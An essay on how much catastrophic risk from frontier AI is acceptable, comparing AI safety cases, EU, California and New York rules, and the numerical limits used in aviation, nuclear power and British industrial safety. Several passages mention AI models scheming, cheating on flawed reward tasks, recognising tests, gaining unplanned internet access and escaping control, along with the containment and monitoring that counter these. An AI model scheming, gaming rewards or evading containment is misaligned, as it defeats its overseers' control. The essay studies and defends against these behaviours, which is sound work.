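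The attack itself would be strong evidence against both top claims, but it would come too late. Before then, evidence could refute "low" only if it were so extreme that nobody would defend the word, for example if nearly every hired attacker got through. The company would learn very little from a year without an attack, because even if the probability of H were 1 in 10, nine years out of ten would pass without one. Any useful refutation therefore has to come from the sub-claims, which need numbers as much as the top claim does.

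One weakness of the second case is that no laboratory trial could establish that only 1 in 1,000 people would go on to carry out H, so that bound depends heavily on the experts. The company may also have overlooked something. If there is a 5% chance that it missed a route to H, and the missed route has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to an attack that year, this alone adds 1 in 400 to the probability, which is more than the whole limit. Writers who promise a low probability have to show both that each hazard is under control and that their list of hazards is close to complete.

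### What AI safety cases have claimed

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to advanced AI, and later work built on its framework. The paper defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and describes four kinds of argument for that claim. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. If AI becomes much more powerful, a developer might also defer to credible AI advisers.

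The first argument is the simplest, but it applies less and less to the strongest models. OpenAI could no longer use it for Astra's cyber abilities after declaring the model Critical.

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but their definition gives no probability for "unlikely". Developers' frameworks don't give one either.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, asks developers to explain why their systems are "safe enough" to develop or deploy. A footnote treats this as interchangeable with saying that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk". This definition is compatible with almost any acceptance criterion but doesn't supply one, so a company has to get it from somewhere else, such as its own framework or a regulator.

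Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, turned these ideas into templates that developers could fill in. One template, for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, includes the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", which amounts to a threshold of zero. No finite set of tests can prove this claim. A single counterexample would refute it, and Astra's attacks on the V8 software would probably have counted as one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* instead criticises the template for placing evidence directly under the claim without an argument connecting them.

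In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the institute listed the choice of top claim among the method's open problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in 2026 by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, gives an example whose top claim is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this claim, the tree lists two hazardous events: the model provides dangerous knowledge about weapons, or it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the tree sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

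Read literally, this top claim also allows no risk, yet the three researchers accept that some residual risk always remains. They leave it to the people involved, including regulators, users and developers, to determine how much risk is acceptable, and leave the final decision to the risk owner. In one of their examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a training method could reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues say that the remainder may be residual risk that the developer accepts, but the tenfold reduction does not show whether 1% is low enough.

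Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases justify a release after the model exists, mainly by showing that testers could not make it do anything terrible. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it did not crash in tests. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. Starting then would also give a company a natural moment to set its risk limit, before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

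### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case became one of the review's main subjects.

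The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, but it "missed the key dangers", according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. The people who worked on the case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave's *Piper 25* speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, adds that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm either.

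A numerical limit on risk would not have saved the Nimrod by itself. If nobody recognises a hazard, its probability is left out of the total, which can then appear to be within any limit. The Nimrod was lost after three decades of service, which is also a reason to be cautious about evidence from experience. METR took some reassurance from Opus 4.6's first weeks in public use, a much shorter record.

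In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He criticised safety cases for their length and obscure language, for audits that checked only the process, and for giving too little say to the people who operated the equipment. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Clymer and colleagues have since proposed, however, that reviewers of AI systems consider a risk case alongside the safety case.

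Defenders of safety cases can also quote Haddon-Cave. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his conclusion that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recalls that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, called safety cases "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues similarly reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for.

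This defence is convincing about the Nimrod, where the writers plainly did poor work. It is less satisfying in general, because it can blame any failure on a badly written safety case. Regulators need to know how often companies under commercial pressure write good ones. Sujan et al. (2016) describe safety cases as an accepted way to show that an organisation manages risk with discipline, but they also cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight.

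### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, eight days into a pause in training and testing its most capable models. It had begun the pause after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

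Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that its cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to foresee.

A detailed account by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out what the documentation should cover:

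- In alignment training, staff should look for flawed tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- For containment, they should secure both the isolated environment in which the model runs and the systems around it, keep attacking those defences to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what the model does.
- For monitoring, they should set deadlines for responding to priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, training pauses automatically.

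A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the case. If somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate it, the company should start a prepared plan to pause all affected training.

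These are sensible precautions against a repeat of the Nimrod failure. The dissent report partly serves as a risk case, since its author must look for what the training team missed. The automatic pauses are better still, because OpenAI set their triggers in advance, so training can stop without anyone having to persuade others.

The vetoes are more open-ended, because the listed requirements don't set a level of risk at which a leader must use one. Suppose the training team puts the chance of a serious escape at 1 in 10,000 and the author of the dissent report puts it at 1 in 100. The team has to respond, but one leader might accept 1 in 100 for an important model while another rejects 1 in 10,000, and both would be following the guidelines.

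OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now uses safety cases alongside other controls. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

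The 35-second limit is a safeguard threshold of the kind that Stelling and colleagues found almost nowhere in 2025, and an auditor could check it by timing the response. It limits how long a runaway job can continue after somebody notices. It does not cover how often such a job may occur or how much harm it may do before anyone notices, and OpenAI does not appear to have set an acceptable level for either in September or November.

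The dissent report also depends on employees who feel free to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms and say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is disputed. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, who could read a safety case without depending on the company for their jobs.

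## What laws and codes require developers to specify

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable models, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to have risk acceptance criteria and to use them.

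### How a company reaches a decision under the EU Code

A company that signs the Code agrees to write a safety framework to ensure that its models' systemic risks "are acceptable". Before it puts a model on the market, it must identify, analyse and evaluate the risks, and if they are not acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the process. The risks it assesses must include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people. The company applies its acceptance criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, leaving a safety margin.

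Measure 4.1 requires the company to "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" as its criteria for each risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though the company may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The company may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four, and only if tiers don't suit those risks.

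The company must then justify how using the tiers "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to define a threshold as a capability without claiming that a model below it was safe enough, but the Code requires them to make and defend that claim. They must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, which their own frameworks mostly leave out, although the Code doesn't specify how to add the risks up.

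The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated what it can do, and that attackers get around the safeguards. For example, if a tier begins at a test score of 60%, a company might treat any model that scores above 45% as having reached it.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must fix the problem before going on, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

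The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with a detailed justification of its verdict. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because a vague claim like "the risk is low" is harder to defend when the company has to write down what would prove it wrong.

### The company chooses the level

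METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for companies that want to comply with the Code of Practice. A model reaches the framework's sample tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that these tiers and safeguards are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice" and that companies should feel free to choose others. It also warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

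Suppose one company sets this tier at eight hours and another at forty. A model that can handle twenty-hour challenges needs the extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both tiers are measurable and describe capabilities, so both companies could comply if they justified their choices well enough.

The Code requires a company to estimate probability and severity, but the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate", or a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact. The company must consider the estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't need a limit to compare the estimate with. One company could estimate a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 50 and another 1 in 50,000, and both could call the risk acceptable.

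The Code allows a company to move a tier after seeing test results, but makes it harder to do so unnoticed. A company must have its framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and by then it may already have most of its test results. It can update the framework later if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the full text within five business days. A company that raised a tier after a worrying test would therefore have to explain the change to the AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

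Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that haven't signed the Code are subject to the same powers and must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

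The Commission can therefore overrule a company that tolerates too much risk, but neither the Act nor the Code defines how much is too much. The Commission would have to argue that the company's tiers or margins were not "appropriate", that the justification failed, or that the model was dangerous regardless of the framework. It would need expertise to make these arguments. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and worried that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

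### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

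The definition addresses probability only with the words "foreseeable and material," and gives no figure for it. Like the severity figures in the voluntary frameworks, it determines which risks a company has to write about but does not limit the risks it may take.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill by folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and exempting risks from information that is already public in much the same form. The exemption is a marginal risk rule whose baseline is what people can already look up, so it covers more as more information becomes public.

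According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law's core requirement is that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the plan must cover cybersecurity and internal governance, and that the developer must review it every year and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the plan.

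California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026). The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, which the voluntary frameworks could not do. But because the state can fine a company only for breaking rules the company wrote itself, the law may encourage vague promises. A company breaks the law if it promises not to release a model when more than 1 in 100 attacks on its filters succeed, and then releases one for which 2 in 100 succeed. A competitor that promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk can release a model with a much worse result, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation.

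Enforcement was another early worry. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies were complying. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since begun to fill this gap with two laws, one to establish independent organisations that can verify the safety of AI systems and another to create a state registry of AI auditors.

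Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the law's provisions "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. Policymakers can then write better rules once they know more.

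This is a sensible reason not to write a number into law in 2025, but only if companies disclose evidence that could be used to set one later. A framework that relies on adjectives provides little such evidence. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If the state required measurable thresholds, as the EU does, companies would have less to gain from being vague.

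### New York's deleted ban

New York's legislature came closer to setting a limit on acceptable risk in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", but it would have made some level of risk illegal regardless of the developer's own framework.

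Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The final version omits the prohibition but requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

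Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to comply

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework and in some ways broader. It applies to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

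OpenAI's test for accepting a risk is much the same as before. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, but the section on acceptance gives no maximum for either. OpenAI still uses "holistic judgment", informed by cutoff scores that staff set in advance, to decide whether a model has reached a new tier.

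OpenAI gives one example of a safety margin: it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This protects against underestimating a model. The Code also requires a margin for the possibility that attackers bypass safeguards, but OpenAI gives no example of that.

OpenAI's framework seems to fall short of Measure 4.1 because it lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release deals with this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code makes no exception for it. The full version sent to the AI Office may include tiers that the public summary leaves out.

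The second problem arose after publication. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September, and the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under the wording of the May framework, OpenAI would therefore have needed to add a fourth tier for cyberattacks before releasing Astra in the EU. It would also have needed to explain which safeguards a Tier 4 model requires, which is harder than deciding how to label Astra.

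Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic describes a tiered system for evaluating models and an approach to safeguards, but does not mention a maximum level of risk.

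Anthropic presents its compliance framework as the document that fulfils its legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary account of best practice and may go further. In its announcement, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 probably would not have prevented this even if Anthropic had done it quietly, because the law's penalties apply to the compliance framework. A company can therefore avoid these penalties by putting its most demanding promises in a separate, voluntary document.

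### Who would set the limit in Washington?

Several proposals in 2026 would have moved some of these decisions from companies to the US government. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders, asking that any federal law empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards and leave states free to go further.

*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Courts have long experience of deciding what is reasonable, but they usually do so after someone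 has been hurt, and it could take years of cases to show AI developers what the duty requires.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes another proposed federal framework for never defining "severe risk", a term on which its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend. The institute compares the framework to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

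The Trump administration finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered. If the framework sets a limit on risk, outsiders can't check whether a released model meets it.

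### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. One option would let an agency act if either the company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards. Anthropic gave no figure for "significant". To prevent overreach, it suggested that the agency might be barred from acting on its own view of the risk. If a company then rated its own risk as "low", the agency could act only if an independent evaluation found a significant risk.

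Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks the cutoff because 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would apparently be acceptable. Any cutoff excludes harms just below it, and California uses nearly the same one. A more serious problem is that "could cause" doesn't specify how likely the harm must be.

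Under the draft, a federal judge would settle that question. Independent evaluators would report dangerous findings to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its own detailed case in court, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, relays an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the bill would require the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on the market.

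Hashim objects more broadly that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a "safe" model. Each judge would in effect set a level of acceptable risk for one model, after the company had built it. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives in July. It would also override those state laws, but it includes standards and licensing for evaluators.

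The draft seems to conflict with some of Anthropic's own recommendations from June. The company had suggested exploring licences for evaluators, whereas the draft lets them certify themselves. It had also said that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime. Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on security and automated AI research, and that its caution reflects Anthropic's experience as the target of a hostile administration. That would explain why the company wants a court between itself and the government, but it doesn't explain why no agency should be allowed to define "safe enough" in advance. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

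### Hazard levels set by government

In November, California's government proposed to take over part of what SB 53 leaves to companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that the state prepared with four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The announcement doesn't specify what level of risk the standards would allow.

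A federal version appeared the same month in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned proposal. It objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Instead, it proposes that the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies define a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard level.

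A common scale would deal with the problem of the eight-hour and forty-hour tiers, because a model with given abilities would need the same safeguards at every company. It would also stop a company from redefining a threshold that its own model was about to cross. But the levels would still be capability thresholds, though written by someone other than the company. An examiner could confirm that a company had installed every safeguard required at its level, but no one would know the chance of a catastrophe with all of them in place.

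The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It doesn't ask the agencies to decide how much risk should remain after a company installs the safeguards for its level.

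## Numerical limits in nuclear power, aviation and industrial safety

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have published figures for acceptable risk for decades, but few of these figures are law. Statutes and regulations mostly state the requirement in words, such as "extremely improbable" or "adequate protection", and the regulator then issues numbers as guidance on what the words mean. California and New York also left a maximum probability out of their AI laws, but unlike in those industries, no regulator has supplied one in guidance.

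### One in a billion per flight hour

American regulations require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable and never result from a single fault. "Catastrophic" means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, interprets "extremely improbable" as a chance on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure back to Concorde, for which British officials worked it out in three steps:

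1. Severe accidents of all kinds happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so those hazards should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft had at most 100 "failure conditions", meaning distinct ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe. An equal share for each is one in a billion.

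In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The officials thus started from the accident rate of their day. They took the third step as a shortcut because they had found it impractical to add up every hazard on Concorde. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, each would comply but the total would be three times the original allowance. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours. Each condition at the limit would cause 0.09 expected catastrophes, and 100 of them would cause 9. Airliners do far better than this in practice, and the FAA has kept the figures because it considers the airliners' safety record acceptable.

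The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
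| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each row pairs a severity with a probability, which is what Stelling and colleagues looked for and did not find in twelve AI frameworks.

Engineers divide the allowance again among the faults that have to coincide. The FAA is especially strict about hidden faults, because a backup that has failed unnoticed gives no protection. In one of its worked examples, a hidden fault arises about 4 times in a million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. The chance that a second part then fails during a flight is 1 in 4 million. The chance of both is therefore one in a billion, but the design does not comply, because the FAA also caps the chance of the hidden fault at 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet that cap.

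The manufacturer does this analysis, and the FAA or its delegates decide whether to accept it. An aircraft must comply with the regulation to get its certificate. The numbers are not binding in the same way, since a manufacturer may propose another method of showing that its design is safe. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough for a design to be accepted if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The ban on catastrophic single faults applies almost regardless of how unlikely the fault is.

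The FAA also leaves some equipment out of the scheme. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for evacuation equipment, because it found no way to calculate the probability of the many situations in which passengers might have to evacuate. For complex electronics and software, it relies partly on "development assurance", which means checking how engineers specified, built and verified the system. An AI model has more in common with these cases than with a hydraulic pump with a known failure rate.

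### The American nuclear safety goals

Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power in 1954 but did not define it. For about two decades, officials licensed reactors without saying how much risk remained, and they had no method for estimating it until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a trial set of numbers the next year. After public consultation and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted two numerical objectives in 1986:

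- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective is about 1 in 2 million. The yearly risk of fatal cancer was about 1 in 500, so the second is about 1 in 500,000.

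The NRC chose 0.1% as a matter of judgment, and many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate. The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. An earlier version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, so a low risk to people far away could have offset a high risk to those near the plant.

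Engineers cannot easily calculate a neighbour's risk of death, because it depends on the weather, the evacuation and much else. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The second figure follows from the first if the containment building holds in nine out of ten core-damage accidents. If an average neighbour had a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release, the yearly risk would be 1/100,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 2 million, which matches the objective for prompt deaths.

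With 100 reactors exactly at these levels, the country could expect one core-damage accident a century and one large early release every thousand years.

The NRC had first tried a different measure, suggesting in its 1986 policy that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. The policy did not define "large", and staff spent years trying to. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission told them to stop work on it.

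None of these figures is a licence condition. NRC staff wrote in a 2000 paper that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation", and in 1990 the Commission had ruled out using numerical objectives as licensing requirements because the estimates were too uncertain. Plants must comply with detailed rules on design and operation, and the NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether those rules are strict enough. Koessler and colleagues see this as a precedent for AI, where a risk threshold could help set capability thresholds without being used to decide each release.

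The goals still affect individual plants. If a plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 a year, the NRC expects any changes its owner proposes on the basis of risk estimates not to increase that frequency. The NRC can also order improvements beyond what adequate protection requires, but only if they make the plant substantially safer and justify their cost. It considers a reduction of 1 in 10,000 a year in core damage frequency clearly substantial.

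The industry has set itself stricter targets. For new reactors, it proposed a core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year. The Commission praised this in 1990 but declined to make it a requirement.

The goals omit two kinds of harm that matter for AI. They do not directly cover contaminated land or economic damage, and the NRC declined to treat economic consequences as equivalent to public health even after the Fukushima accident in 2011. California's AI law, by contrast, counts $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe. The 1983 version of the goals also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also judges security qualitatively. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that an "intelligent adversary" plans attacks in ways that are poorly suited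 to numerical estimates. Terrorists with biological weapons and criminals who attack computer networks are intelligent adversaries too, so nuclear safety goals are a better precedent for limits on AI accidents than for limits on misuse.

### Britain's limits and the 50-death criterion

HSE first published its thinking on tolerable risk for nuclear power stations on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE recalls that many experts thought the figures too uncertain to publish and too hard for most people to understand, and that others expected a public discussion to provoke needless objections. It published the figures anyway because it thought people were already worried and should have an accurate account of the risks.

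*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to work in general in 2001. HSE gives three yearly risks of death for an individual:

- Above 1 in 1,000, a risk is unacceptable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups.
- Above 1 in 10,000, it is unacceptable for members of the public on whom somebody imposes it "in the wider interest of society".
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both.

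Between the upper and lower figures, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE chose the lowest figure by comparison with everyday life. People run a risk of death from all causes of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and accept a risk of about 1 in a million from electricity. The upper limits are much higher, and HSE admits that they "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, the death rate in farming, forestry and related work was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. An operator that cites meeting such a limit as an achievement may therefore be doing only what almost all operators do.

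HSE generally advises against a significant housing development near a chemical plant if a typical resident's risk would be above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. One reason HSE is stricter here is that refusing permission for new homes costs relatively little compared with altering existing sites. An AI developer that sets a limit only after training an expensive model faces costs similar to those of altering an existing site.

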